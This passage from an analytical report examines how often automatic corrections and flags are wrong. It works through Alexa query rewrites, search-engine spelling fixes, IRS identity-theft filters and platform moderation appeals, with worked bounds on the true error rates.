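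Rewrites that showed no clear difference are not counted, and these must include many of the rarer ones. For example, a rewrite that raised the defect rate from 20% to 30% would need about 250 requests in each group to count as a loss. Amazon also used a test of this kind to remove bad rewrites from the table, and the paper does not explain whether the removed ones still counted as losses.

The 8% is a share of rewrites, not of requests or people. If twelve helpful rewrites each applied to 1,000 requests and one harmful rewrite applied to 50,000, the ratio would still be 12 to 1. In practice, harmful rewrites probably apply to fewer requests each than helpful ones, because a harmful rewrite of a very common request would soon fail Amazon's test. But a rewrite that counts as a win can still be wrong for many of the people it affects.

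### People who meant the rarer thing

Ponnusamy and colleagues give two examples of bad rewrites, one of which changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne". They suggest the original request had often failed for a time, so people asked for something similar instead. This would fit the history of *Tha Carter V*, which came out in 2018 after years of delay. People may accept a second choice after a failure, and the session logs look the same as when they get what they first wanted.

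In the other, "play swaggy playlist" became "shuffle my songs". People who can't get a particular playlist try many different requests, and the ones they share tend to be generic and nearly always work. A generic request can therefore get the highest score even though it drops everything specific in the original. The researchers think this type of error is easy to fix with rules or an extra ranking step. Changes to a song or artist are harder to filter because they are often right, as with Imagine Dragons. For those, Amazon relied on automatically removing rewrites that performed worse than the original wording, a check it was running every four hours by 2021.

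That check protects the majority. In the example of 100 sessions, 70 people don't get what they want from the original wording. If Alexa replaces it, the 40 who wanted the alternative get it immediately, but the 30 who meant what they said now fail, along with the 30 who would have given up anyway. The failure rate falls from 70% to 60%, so the rewrite passes the check and, with enough traffic, counts as a win, although it is a false correction for 30% of users.

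For those people, it is also a false correction every time. *Graph Meets LLM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), another paper from Amazon, describes a customer whose request comes through as "play abcdefg". A shared table would turn this into a request for the alphabet song, but the customer wants "abcdefu", by the singer Gayle. Repeating the request would produce the same text and the same replacement. The customer would have to reword it, for example by adding the singer's name, without knowing that Alexa had changed the original.

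### Whether asking is worth the trouble

Alexa could ask for confirmation before every rewrite, for example "Did you mean the alphabet song?" Ponnusamy and colleagues reject this because it would be "an added friction". The A/B test compared silent rewriting only with no rewriting, so it does not show whether asking first would work better.

The earlier calculation for corrections, in which *q* is the probability that the person meant the original, can also cover asking a question, with C_a as the harm from asking. If people answer correctly, asking is the least harmful option when C_a is below both *q* × C_f (the expected harm from rewriting silently) and (1 − *q*) × C_m (the expected harm from leaving the request alone). If a question is a fifth as bad as either kind of error, it is worth asking when *q* is between 20% and 80%.

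For "maj and dragons", *q* is close to zero, so asking the user would only waste time. If most of Alexa's rewrites are like that, the designers are right not to ask every time. But in the example of 100 sessions, 30 people meant the original and 40 meant the alternative. Among those 70, *q* is 43%, well inside the range where asking is worthwhile. The objection to asking every time does not apply to asking only when *q* is in that range.

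Asking is more useful if Alexa stores the answer. Someone who requests the same song every day would then hear one question instead of getting a long run of false corrections. A table shared by all customers cannot store individual answers. Asking would also give Amazon a direct estimate of how often people meant what they originally said, which silent rewriting does not.

Alexa often announces what it is about to play, so people may notice that the song is wrong. But they can't tell whether Alexa misheard them, failed to find the song or changed their request.

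### Learning from its own rewrites

Once Alexa was rewriting requests, its logs no longer showed what would have happened without rewriting. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can mislead the system. If the system correctly changes "play theme" to "play team by lorde" but the log leaves out the rewrite, "play theme" seems to work well, so the system stops rewriting it. The request then fails again, the system relearns the rewrite, and the cycle repeats.

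The opposite problem arises if the log treats the rewrite as a step towards what the customer wanted. If "play la da dee" was working and the system wrongly changes it to "play lady", the log starts to make the original request look defective, which then counts as evidence for the wrong rewrite.

The 2022 version compares how a request performs with and without its rewrite, and gives the rewrite more weight the more likely it is to be an improvement. It also gives a rewrite less credit if people then say something close to the replacement wording, since this suggests they still hadn't got what they wanted. In nearly six weeks of live tests across six languages, it reduced defects by a net 22.73% (German) to 31.22% (French) compared with the older system.

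Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that for rare or very personal requests, what the new system learns depends entirely on "the more prevalent cohort". They don't consider this serious in practice because other, personalised components can handle such requests. They also warn that if a widely used rewrite suddenly becomes wrong, its long record of success could keep it in use until a comparable volume of complaints builds up, although separate checks reduce the risk.

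### Using each person's history

Personalised rewriting interprets a phrase by what this person has asked for before, rather than by what most people mean by it. Roshan-Ghias, Mathialagan and colleagues (2020) tested it on smart-home requests in *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents*. If the recogniser transcribes a request as "launch room on", and the customer has never successfully used a "launch room" but often switches on the laundry room, then "laundry room on" is the better guess.

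The researchers gave a model four weeks of each customer's successful requests and tested whether it could predict how that customer would rephrase a request that had just failed. With the threshold set so that 90% of its rewrites were right, the best version found 42.0% of the possible rewrites. A similar model without the personal history could not reach 90% at any threshold.

This was an offline test, and people's own rephrasings are an imperfect guide to what they first meant. Someone who asks for the television and then for the lamp may have changed their mind. More importantly for false corrections, every request in the test had already failed, so the results don't show how often the model would override a request that was working.

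Chen and colleagues found that about half of the requests people made in a given week had no match in their own past year of successful requests, and that defects were roughly 7% more common among these. To fill the gap, they borrow requests from customers with similar tastes, which they report worked significantly better in a live test. This should help when someone asks for a song that is popular among similar listeners, but it can't do much for a request that is unusual even in that group. The larger pool of possible replacements also contains more wrong ones.

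### Search engines

Google has run a similar live test on spoken searches. *Mondegreen* (Sodhi, Chio and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that looks for cases where people abandoned a search and, within about a minute, made a similar-sounding one that led to a click. The system rewrote 1.76% of searches. Among these, clicks that led to extended use of a result rose by 9.49%, and searches that people had to refine fell by 7.09%.

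Clicks fell by 11.70% in the quarter of the test data that came from Google's own speech recogniser. The researchers attribute this to training mostly on data from other companies' recognisers. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 21.84% fall to a 0.18% fall, and this was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the true effect could be small or absent. If the fall is real, a group that had been served relatively well became worse off despite the overall improvement.

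Sodhi and colleagues call rewriting "very intrusive". When the system's confidence was lower, it showed a suggestion instead, and after a rewrite it let people return to their original wording. This option to go back demands less of people than a question does, because those who are happy with the result can ignore it. Sodhi and colleagues do not report how many people used it.

Li, Chen and colleagues studied Microsoft's search engine in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014). They give the example of the query "CCN", which may be a typo for "CNN" or exactly what the person wanted, and point out that a human judge may be unable to tell which. The search engine could fetch results for several versions of a query. For a week, they randomly varied which extra versions it used for a small fraction of users and measured the effect on clicks. The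 experiment always included the version that the software ranked first, to avoid giving people bad results, so it can't show how people would have fared without that version.

No search engine appears to have published how often people reject automatic spelling corrections. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Phrase-Based Spelling Error Models from Clickthrough Data*, collected about three million corrections from browser logs, all of which people had accepted by clicking on a "did you mean" suggestion. They left out automatic corrections because, by their account, users had no chance to approve or disapprove of them.

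The nearest figure comes from Google. *Search using your terms, verbatim* (Anderson, 2011) reports that people typed the "+" operator, which made Google search for an exact term, in less than half a percent of searches, and that two thirds of those uses were incorrect. Correct uses therefore made up less than 0.17% of all searches. However, Google had presumably not corrected most searches, and many people would not have known that the operator existed. After Google removed it, enough people complained that the company added a setting for searching the exact words.

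A rejection rate would be easy to calculate wherever a search engine shows users that it changed their query. The Russian search engine Yandex corrects a query when the probability of a typo exceeds a preset value, then shows a message with a link to the original wording, according to its help page *My query is corrected automatically*. The rejection rate would be the number of clicks on that link divided by the number of corrections. Like a keyboard's undo record, it would miss people who didn't notice the change.

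## Fraud alerts: what is found when flagged people are asked or investigated

Fraud investigators can ask people whether an alert was false, whereas keyboard makers and search engines have to infer from people's behaviour whether a correction was wrong. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) asks millions of times a year. When it suspects that an identity thief filed a tax return, it holds the refund and writes to the taxpayer, unless it can settle the question from its own records. In most recent years, more than half of the returns it flagged were legitimate.

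The thief uses someone's name, Social Security number and other details to file a return and claim a refund. Victims often find out only when the IRS rejects their own return because it already has one with that number. A return counts as legitimate here if the person named on it filed it, even if it contains errors or false claims, which the IRS looks for separately.

### How the IRS flags and checks a return

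The IRS used 76 identity-theft filters in the 2025 filing season, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The filters compare returns with known and suspected thefts. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, explains that the IRS scores each return and holds those above a threshold. Analysts also pick out suspicious returns by hand.

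Some flagged returns are not unusual. After data breaches, the IRS lists the stolen taxpayer numbers and stops returns that use them, according to an earlier TIGTA audit, *The Taxpayer Protection Program Includes Processes and Procedures That Are Generally Effective* (2018). The real owner of a stolen number can therefore file an ordinary return and still have to prove who they are, so the share of flagged returns that turn out to be legitimate is only a rough guide to how often unusual returns are honest.

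The IRS first tries to confirm a flagged return using data it already has. In 2024 and the first eleven months of 2025, it settled 955,000 cases without sending a notice and sent 6.5 million notices asking people to verify their identity. If someone succeeds, the IRS processes the return. If they fail, or report that the return isn't theirs, the IRS removes it. If nobody replies, the IRS assumes that a thief filed it and does not pay the refund.

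In the 2023 filing season, honest taxpayers took an average of 52 days to respond, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Study Why Taxpayers Often Take a Long Time to Authenticate Their Identity*. TIGTA found that, for returns processed in 2023 and 2024, the IRS then took an average of 13 days to post the return to the person's account, which brings the total to about nine weeks. In 2017, flagged taxpayers who got a refund waited 46 days on average, but 21% of them waited more than 60 days. None of these figures include people who never got through the process.

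### How often flagged returns were legitimate

The IRS's "false detection rate" is the share of flagged returns that turn out to be legitimate. TIGTA and the Taxpayer Advocate Service have published it for most years since 2017.

| Year | Legitimate share of flagged returns |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 65% |
| 2020 | 62% |
| 2021 | 61% |
| 2022 | 47% |
| 2023 | 55% |
| 2024 | 52% |

From 2018 to 2022 the average was 59%. These rates can be high even when the false-positive rate is low, because thefts are rare. In 2024 the IRS flagged 2.4 million legitimate returns out of 163.5 million total returns, a share TIGTA gives as 1.4%. That is close to the false-positive rate, since nearly all returns are legitimate.

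Before 2024, some IRS filters skipped returns with a particular feature, which the published audit blacks out. The IRS stopped skipping these returns when it noticed more fraud among them. With the wider filters, the number of returns flagged rose from 78,000 in 2023 to 263,000 in 2024, and the share of flagged returns that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%.

The share of legitimate returns among the extra flags was higher than 50%, at about 62%. The IRS flagged 185,000 more returns with this feature in 2024 than in 2023, and the number of legitimate returns among those flagged rose by about 114,000, from about 17,000 to about 131,000. The 62% is only a rough estimate of the change's effect, because the mix of returns may also have differed between the two years. But it is a better guide to whether the change was worthwhile than the overall rate, which includes returns the old filters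 would have caught anyway.

### Returns that nobody answers for

The published rate depends heavily on how the IRS counts people who don't reply. In 2022 it suspended 4.8 million returns and asked the taxpayers to authenticate themselves. By the end of the year, it had released about two million, and taxpayers had confirmed nearly 255,000 as identity theft. More than 2.5 million were still unresolved because nobody had authenticated them.

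The 2024 figures are similar. The IRS flagged 4.4 million returns, of which 2.4 million were legitimate and 185,000 were confirmed thefts. About 1.8 million were neither.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Found legitimate | 42% | 55% |
| Confirmed as theft | 5% | 4% |
| Neither | 53% | 41% |
| Legitimate share if every unsettled return was a theft | 42% | 55% |
| Legitimate share if every unsettled return was honest | 95% | 96% |

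The percentages in this table come from rounded counts taken at particular dates, so the first row does not exactly match the published rates of 47% and 52%. The date matters because people keep authenticating long after the deadline and confirmed thefts accumulate slowly. By 26 February 2026, early in that year's filing season, the IRS had confirmed only about 19,000 thefts (TIGTA, 2026).

The published rates are close to the lower end of these ranges, which suggests that the IRS leaves unanswered returns in the denominator and treats them as fraudulent. The 2017 figures also suggest this. The IRS reported that 65% of flagged returns were legitimate and that it had identified 670,857, or 33%, as identity theft. These add up to 98%, so the IRS must have counted almost every return not shown to be legitimate as identity theft.

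Leaving out the unanswered returns would not solve the problem, because thieves have good reason not to reply. In 2024, 93% of the settled returns were legitimate, but that figure is probably too high. The true share of legitimate returns lies between the two figures.

Counting unanswered letters as fraud also makes the rate hard to compare between years. If fewer honest people reply, the measured rate falls and the filters appear to have improved. The Taxpayer Advocate Service welcomed the drop from 61% in 2021 to 47% in 2022, but about half of the authentication letters went unanswered, so the drop is only weak evidence that the filters improved.

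Honest people fail to reply for several reasons. The IRS sends the letter to the address on the suspicious return and won't redirect it if the taxpayer calls with a new address, because the caller might be the thief. It doesn't track how many letters come back as undeliverable. Some people receive the letter but can't understand it, especially if English is their second language. In 2023, only about 31% of those who called the dedicated line for help reached an IRS employee.

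### What happened when the letters went out again

In *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024), the Taxpayer Advocate Service describes writing to people whose refunds had been frozen for almost three years, to test whether not replying to the IRS meant fraud. The IRS normally sent one letter. It had stopped sending a second in late 2020 because of paper shortages and a surge in fraudulent returns.

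The researchers first looked for unanswered returns that were probably honest. For example, the person must have claimed a refund the following year without triggering an identity-theft flag, and the withholding reported on the return could not exceed the employer's figure by more than $100. About 88,000 people met all the criteria. They drew a random sample of nearly 4,000 of these people, balanced by state and income, and sent each one two letters about a month apart offering help with authentication. The other 84,000 or so served as a comparison group.

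Of those who received the letters, 7.2% authenticated themselves, compared with 3.1% of the comparison group. Before the letters went out, the rate had been about 3% in both groups. The letters therefore prompted about four in every hundred recipients to claim a return that the IRS had attributed to a thief, and another three would have done so anyway.

This is good evidence that some silent taxpayers are honest, but not of how many. The 93% who still did not authenticate could be thieves, people who had moved, or people who had given up. About 1,100 of the letters came back or went to people whose address appeared to have changed. Leaving out those people and 25 who had died would raise the authentication rate from 7% to about 10%, if none of them had authenticated. Callers also heard a warning that a reply could take up to four weeks, and staff closed some cases too early. A prompt second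 letter might work much better than one sent three years later.

The result also can't be applied to unanswered returns in general, because the researchers deliberately chose from the most promising ones. The IRS had archived 1.6 million returns for that tax year after receiving no reply. By October 2024, people had authenticated 49,510 archived returns from that year, after an average of 18 months. That is equivalent to about 3% of the 1.6 million and is a minimum for the honest share, provided that few of those people were impostors.

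People who replied also had a higher median income than people who didn't ($16,300 compared with $6,700). If poorer people are less likely to reply even when they are honest, a rate based on replies will understate false flags most for the poorest group. The Taxpayer Advocate Service argues that sending these people more letters may do little to help, which makes accurate filters more important for them.

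A better estimate would require investigators to take a random sample of all unanswered returns and try to settle each one by other means, such as contacting the person at their latest address, checking their employer's records or visiting them. They would not resolve every case, but even a modest sample would narrow the range considerably.

### When the thief answers

Authentication can also wrongly clear a thief. The IRS asks questions that only the real taxpayer should be able to answer, but the US Government Accountability Office found in *Identity Theft and Tax Fraud* (2016) that thieves can pass by using stolen personal information. The IRS then releases the refund and counts the return as legitimate. Asking works best when only the honest person knows the answer, which is least likely when the crime depends on stolen personal information.

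The formula for undone autocorrections also works for these two errors. If the IRS clears a share *c* of all flagged returns, a fraction *h* of the honest ones and a fraction *f* of the fraudulent ones, the true legitimate share is

(*c* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

With *c* at 52%, as in 2024, the result depends on the other two values as follows.

| Honest returns cleared | No thief passes | 5% of thieves' returns pass |
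|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 52% |
| 85% | 61% | 59% |
| 70% | 74% | 72% |

These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *h* or *f* for all flagged returns. Over the ranges shown, unanswered letters affect the estimate more than successful impostors do. If only 70% of honest taxpayers complete verification, nearly three quarters of the flags are false, compared with the official rate of 52%.

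The IRS also releases some flagged returns without establishing who filed them, because a further weekly analysis rates them as unlikely to be thefts. It released almost 634,000 this way between 2023 and 2025. TIGTA does not specify how these returns are counted in the published rate. If the IRS counts them as legitimate, the rate partly reflects a second prediction, but if the IRS leaves them out, the rate omits the flags it had most reason to think were wrong.

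### Checking records instead of asking

The IRS has other filters for people who file in their own names but may be claiming too much. The evidence in these cases comes mainly from documents, such as an employer's report of wages and tax withheld. These filters, too, often flag legitimate returns. In 2019 one new filter stopped nearly 1.1 million returns, and the IRS eventually paid more than half of the refunds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Refund Delays Continue to Be Big Problem for IRS, Advocate Says* (2020). Of the returns stopped by the other filters of this type, 71% were legitimate.

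Checking records, unlike sending letters, doesn't depend on the taxpayer replying, but the records may not exist yet when the return arrives. By 15 April 2024, people had filed 20 million returns that reported pension and similar retirement income, and the IRS lacked the matching form for 15 million of them. Payers have until 31 March to send these forms, but many people file in January or February. TIGTA recommended an earlier deadline because the gap allows fraud.

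Missing records can also cause false flags. In *False Positive Rates*, a published exchange with the IRS, the Taxpayer Advocate Service describes two of the filters, which select returns that claim certain tax credits for working people or parents when the IRS has no document to support the income, or has one that doesn't match. It also asked the IRS to check whether the outside record would produce a larger refund than the taxpayer claimed. If it would, the taxpayer has made a mistake that cost them money, which is hardly fraud, and holding their refund protects nobody.

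### Why the IRS accepts so many false flags

IRS officials say a higher score threshold would flag fewer honest returns but let more thieves get paid. New filters also tend to start with high error rates, and thieves increasingly copy details from their victims' earlier returns.

The IRS also argues that a false flag harms a taxpayer less than a missed theft. Once a thief's return is on someone's account, the victim has to go through a separate assistance programme. The agency aims to resolve these cases in 120 days, but they took an average of 676 days in fiscal year 2024, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Identity Theft* (2024), and about 18 months by the IRS's account in the 2026 audit. The IRS's comparison is fair, but its own backlog causes part of the harm from a missed theft.

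The threshold discussed earlier gives a rough test if we count only the time honest people wait, which is nine weeks for a false flag and 18 months for a missed theft. Flagging a return then reduces the expected wait as long as the probability that it is legitimate is below about 90%. By this standard, a filter whose flags are 52% legitimate could be flagging far too few returns.

That calculation assumes that every honest person eventually gets their refund. If a fifth of them instead lose it because they never reply, and losing it is as bad as waiting 18 months, the average harm from a false flag more than doubles and the threshold falls to about 77%.

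The IRS found 62% of the extra returns flagged by the wider filter legitimate, but if we again assume that it cleared only four fifths of the honest ones, about 77% were honest. Counting only waiting time, the benefits and harms of the change would then roughly balance. Including the money at stake would favour the IRS's decision, since refunds claimed on flagged returns averaged about $9,700 in 2024. Giving more weight to people who need their refund for rent or food would count against it. In fiscal year 2023, nearly 69% of the taxpayers whose returns the identity-theft filters selected had incomes at or below 250% of the federal poverty level.

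The Taxpayer Advocate Service has pressed the IRS to limit false flags. In one set of recommendations, it asked that legitimate returns make up at most 35% of those flagged in 2018 and at most 20% from 2019. According to *Fraud Detection*, another of the published exchanges, the IRS had aimed for 49% in 2017, but the result was 65%. The IRS later rejected a fixed maximum, arguing that it has to respond quickly as criminals change their methods. The Taxpayer Advocate Service replied that the IRS already sets targets for revenue and for the number of returns it selects, and that a target range for false flags would leave room for unexpected changes.

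A target for the false detection rate would be risky while the IRS counts flagged returns as fraud when the filer doesn't respond. The IRS could meet the target by improving its filters, but the measured rate would also fall if its letters became harder to understand or its phone line harder to reach. Sending a second letter would help more honest people get their refunds, but it would also raise the official rate.

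## Content moderation: what reversals on appeal do and do not show

Social media platforms mostly remove a post first and leave it to the user to object, whereas the IRS writes to people whose returns it still suspects after checking its own records. A false correction here is the removal of something that the platform's own rules permit. In December 2025, for example, a photographer in Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with both nipples blurred, as its rules require. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears such disputes, sided with the photographer, according to its *Transparency Report*. Facebook's owner, Meta, restored the photo in March 2026.

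Platforms look for more than unusual posts. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook limits how fast an account can act, because very fast activity suggests a bot. It also searches for copies of material it has already banned and uses AI models to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. The figures below cover removals of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to how often unusual posts are permitted.

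### How often platforms reverse themselves

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users contest a moderation decision through the platform's own complaint system. In about two years, users contested 165 million decisions this way and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions were based on the platforms' own terms rather than the law.

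Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives a higher rate, using totals from the reports that the largest services filed for the second half of 2025. The services fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%.

| Service | Complaints (millions) | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7.0 | 9.6% |
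| Facebook | 6.6 | 30.1% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 | 11.8% |

Maynard's table doesn't name the Instagram and Facebook rows, but readers can identify them from the accompanying list of the largest services. Meta's report for the previous half-year also supports the Facebook row. It lists about 6.7 million complaints from people whose posts, listings, accounts or earnings Facebook had restricted, 27% of which succeeded. That count excludes advertising, which Meta reports jointly for Facebook and Instagram.

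The 39.1% is an average over very different businesses. For the five social platforms in the table, the rate is 35%. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without outcomes, so Maynard left them out. The overall rate would be 28% if Google rejected all of them and 56% if it granted them all.

Even for one platform, the share of appeals that succeed depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, approved 3,255 user appeals, rejected 2,960 and set aside 1,441 as duplicates. It reports that 43% succeeded, but the figure is 52% if duplicates are excluded.

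A decision can be reversed on appeal even if it was right when it was made. A shop might restore a listing because the seller has since supplied a missing document, which could explain some of the very high reversal rates at SHEIN and Google Shopping. Wrong decisions can also survive an appeal, since a reviewer who sees the same post again with no new information may well repeat the original mistake. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

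### From contested decisions to all decisions

Users choose which decisions to contest, so the reversal rate can be far from the share of all decisions that were wrong. Suppose they appeal a fraction *a* of all decisions and reviewers reverse a fraction *r* of those. Assume, generously, that the reviewers are always right. Then a fraction *a* × *r* of all decisions was wrong and came to light. Nobody has reviewed the other 1 − *a*. If all of those were right, the wrong share of all decisions is *a* × *r*. If all of them were wrong, it is *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*). The true share must therefore satisfy

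*a* × *r* ≤ wrong share ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*).

If users appeal 1% of decisions and win 30% of those appeals, between 0.3% and 99.3% of all decisions were wrong. If *a* is the share of decisions appealed, the width of this range is 1 − *a*, whatever the reversal rate. Appeals therefore narrow the range only slightly unless users contest a large share of decisions.

Reversals on appeal leave the share of removals that were wrong highly uncertain. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and other unpaid items in the EU, received 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,000 items. The appeal rate *a* was therefore about 9.5% and the reversal rate *r* about 35%, which puts the wrong share between 3.3% and 94%. These figures are approximate because some complaints concerned removals from earlier periods. The upper bound is not a plausible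 estimate, partly because nearly half of the removals were for spam, but ruling it out takes evidence other than appeals.

Meta also breaks the numbers down by the reason for removal, which shows how much the choice to complain matters.

| Reason for removal | Contested | Restored, of contested | Restored, of all removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
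| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All reasons | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored the same share of all removals for cybersecurity as for hateful conduct, even though appeals against cybersecurity removals were about eight times as likely to succeed. People whose posts were removed as hateful conduct were about eight times as likely to appeal, but they usually lost. A plausible explanation is that they often disagreed with the rule itself, while people who post malicious links rarely appeal, so most users who appeal cybersecurity removals are innocent. The data can't confirm this, and the last column gives only a minimum in every row.

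A similar breakdown for later periods would be less useful. *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), a review by the Danish research centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Facebook put 70% of its moderation decisions for the second half of 2025 into vague "other" categories. The figure for Snapchat was 91%.

The error rate for account bans is even more uncertain. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Users contested 3.5% of the closures and won 23% of those appeals, so the share of closures that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8% to 97%. Most of the accounts were presumably fake, and someone running thousands of fake accounts can open new ones more easily than appeal. If an AI company published only its numbers of bans, appeals and reinstatements, readers would have the same kind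 of difficulty estimating how many bans were wrong.

Combining Maynard's complaint counts with the numbers of moderation actions in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gives estimates of *a*, the share of actions that users contest, for other platforms. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms in the second half of 2025, so users contested about 6% of them, and at least 2.8% were wrong if the reversals were right. Instagram reported 55.9 million such actions, so users contested 15.5%, and at least 6.2% were wrong on the same assumption. The upper limits on the share of wrong actions are 97% for TikTok and 91% for Instagram.

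These estimates are rough for two reasons. The DSA also lets people complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported, and some platforms may include these complaints in their complaint totals. On Facebook in the first half of 2025, people who had reported posts and comments filed 1.9 million such complaints, and about 10% led to a removal. The action counts are also unreliable. Platforms must enter each decision in a public EU database, and Trujillo and colleagues found that the database often differs from the totals platforms publish. Using the database's lower count of 169.2 million actions for TikTok would raise the contested share from 6% to 9%.

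### When nobody complains

In its published accuracy figures, TikTok appears to count every decision as correct unless it was overturned. Its *DSA Transparency report* for the last quarter of 2023 defined the error rate of automated moderation as the proportion of videos and ads for which the company overturned the original decision. By that measure, the error rate was 1.4% and the accuracy 98.6%.

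More recently, TikTok stated that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", as Social Media Today reported. The remaining 2.4% is close to the 2.8% of all its actions that TikTok reversed after complaints, and the two figures differ partly because the 2.8% includes decisions by human moderators. This suggests that "confirmed" still means "not overturned". If so, TikTok is reporting the lowest possible error rate as if it were the actual one.

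This kind of accuracy figure rises when complaining becomes harder. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 10,000 removals are wrong, and 300 of the affected users complain and win. The platform's measured accuracy is 97%. If it then hides the complaint button and only 100 users complain and win, the figure rises to 99%, even though the platform made the same mistakes. The IRS's false detection rate has the same weakness, because the IRS counts unanswered letters as fraud.

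Meta reports the share of automated removals that it later restored, but warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For unpaid posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The higher rate in Maltese could mean that Facebook's software handles the language poorly, or that Maltese speakers complain more often.

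### Disputes that reach an outside body

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA, though the body's decisions do not bind the platform. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, or only about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's policies. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it reviewed nearly 600 removals and overturned 52% of them. The rate was 55% for Facebook, 49% for TikTok and 47% for Instagram. The rate varied more by policy than by platform. The centre overturned 65% of removals under the rules on restricted goods and services and 43% of those for harassment and bullying, but none of the 12 for misinformation.

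The centre's headline figure of 59% covers every dispute in which it could review the content. Most of these disputes concerned posts that the platform had left up despite a report, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of them. Those disagreements are missed violations, the opposite of false corrections, so the 59% does not measure how often platforms remove too much. The centre also reviewed fewer than 150 account suspensions and overturned about 35% of them.

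When a platform sends nothing to review, the centre can make a default decision in the user's favour. It made 7,378 of these, 72% of all its decisions. A default decision shows that the platform did not supply the content and does not show whether the platform misjudged it. Counting defaults together with decisions overturned after review would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

By Maynard's count, 85.5% of the disputes that all outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. If the platforms' reports count default decisions as losses, much of that 85.5% could reflect missing files. The European Commission gives a lower figure of 52% for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that outside bodies closed in the first half of 2025. The Commission's figure matches the centre's 52% only by coincidence, since it covers a different period and several bodies,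 and is not limited to removals.

The missing content also limits what we can infer from the centre's own 52%. The centre made nearly 1,800 decisions about removals, around two thirds of them by default. The share of these removals that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if the platforms were right in every default case, to 84%, if they were wrong in every one. Platforms may fail to send content because they can't find it or because they expect to lose, and the centre can't tell which.

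### Why close cases reach a judge

The cases courts decide are a poor sample of all disputes. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (George Priest and Benjamin Klein, 1984) gives the best-known explanation. When both sides can predict the outcome, they do better to settle and save the cost of a trial. The cases that go to trial are therefore mostly close ones, where the two sides can easily disagree about who will win.

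Suppose €1,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side €200. If the plaintiff expects to win with probability *p*, the least they should accept is €1,000 × *p* − €200. If the defendant puts that probability at *d*, the most they should pay is €1,000 × *d* + €200. No settlement satisfies both when

1,000*p* − 200 > 1,000*d* + 200,

which means that *p* must exceed *d* by more than 40 percentage points. Such a large disagreement is unlikely when one side has an obviously strong case. As both sides get better at predicting, the remaining cases cluster more tightly around the line, about as many on one side as on the other. Plaintiffs then win about half of them, provided that the two sides have equal amounts at stake.

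In this model, we cannot infer from a 50% win rate how often defendants in general were at fault. A careless platform and a careful one could both lose half of the disputes that reached a judge, because each would have conceded its obvious mistakes.

This model fits the centre's 52% poorly. Users pay nothing to submit a dispute to the centre, so they have little reason to drop weak cases. Many don't know the rules well enough to predict the outcome. A platform doesn't bargain with a user over a removed post, and it may have little at stake in any one case, while the user may have lost their income. Platforms also influence which cases the centre can review by failing to send it content, and the model doesn't account for this.

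The theory fits internal complaints even less well. The platform judges complaints against its own decisions, and reversal rates range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at SHEIN, with no sign of convergence on 50%. But as in the theory, the win rate among contested cases depends on who contests and who concedes, as well as on how many mistakes the platform made.

### Checking a random sample

A platform can avoid these problems by drawing a random sample of its removals, including uncontested ones, and having people judge each one again. Meta now does this and publishes the result. Its *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label samples of removed content in multiple languages as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree.

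Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gave the first worldwide results, with more than 90% of removals correct on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gave figures of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026.

The 2025 report also states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content people produced. This is roughly the false-positive rate, and it makes the same mistakes seem negligible.

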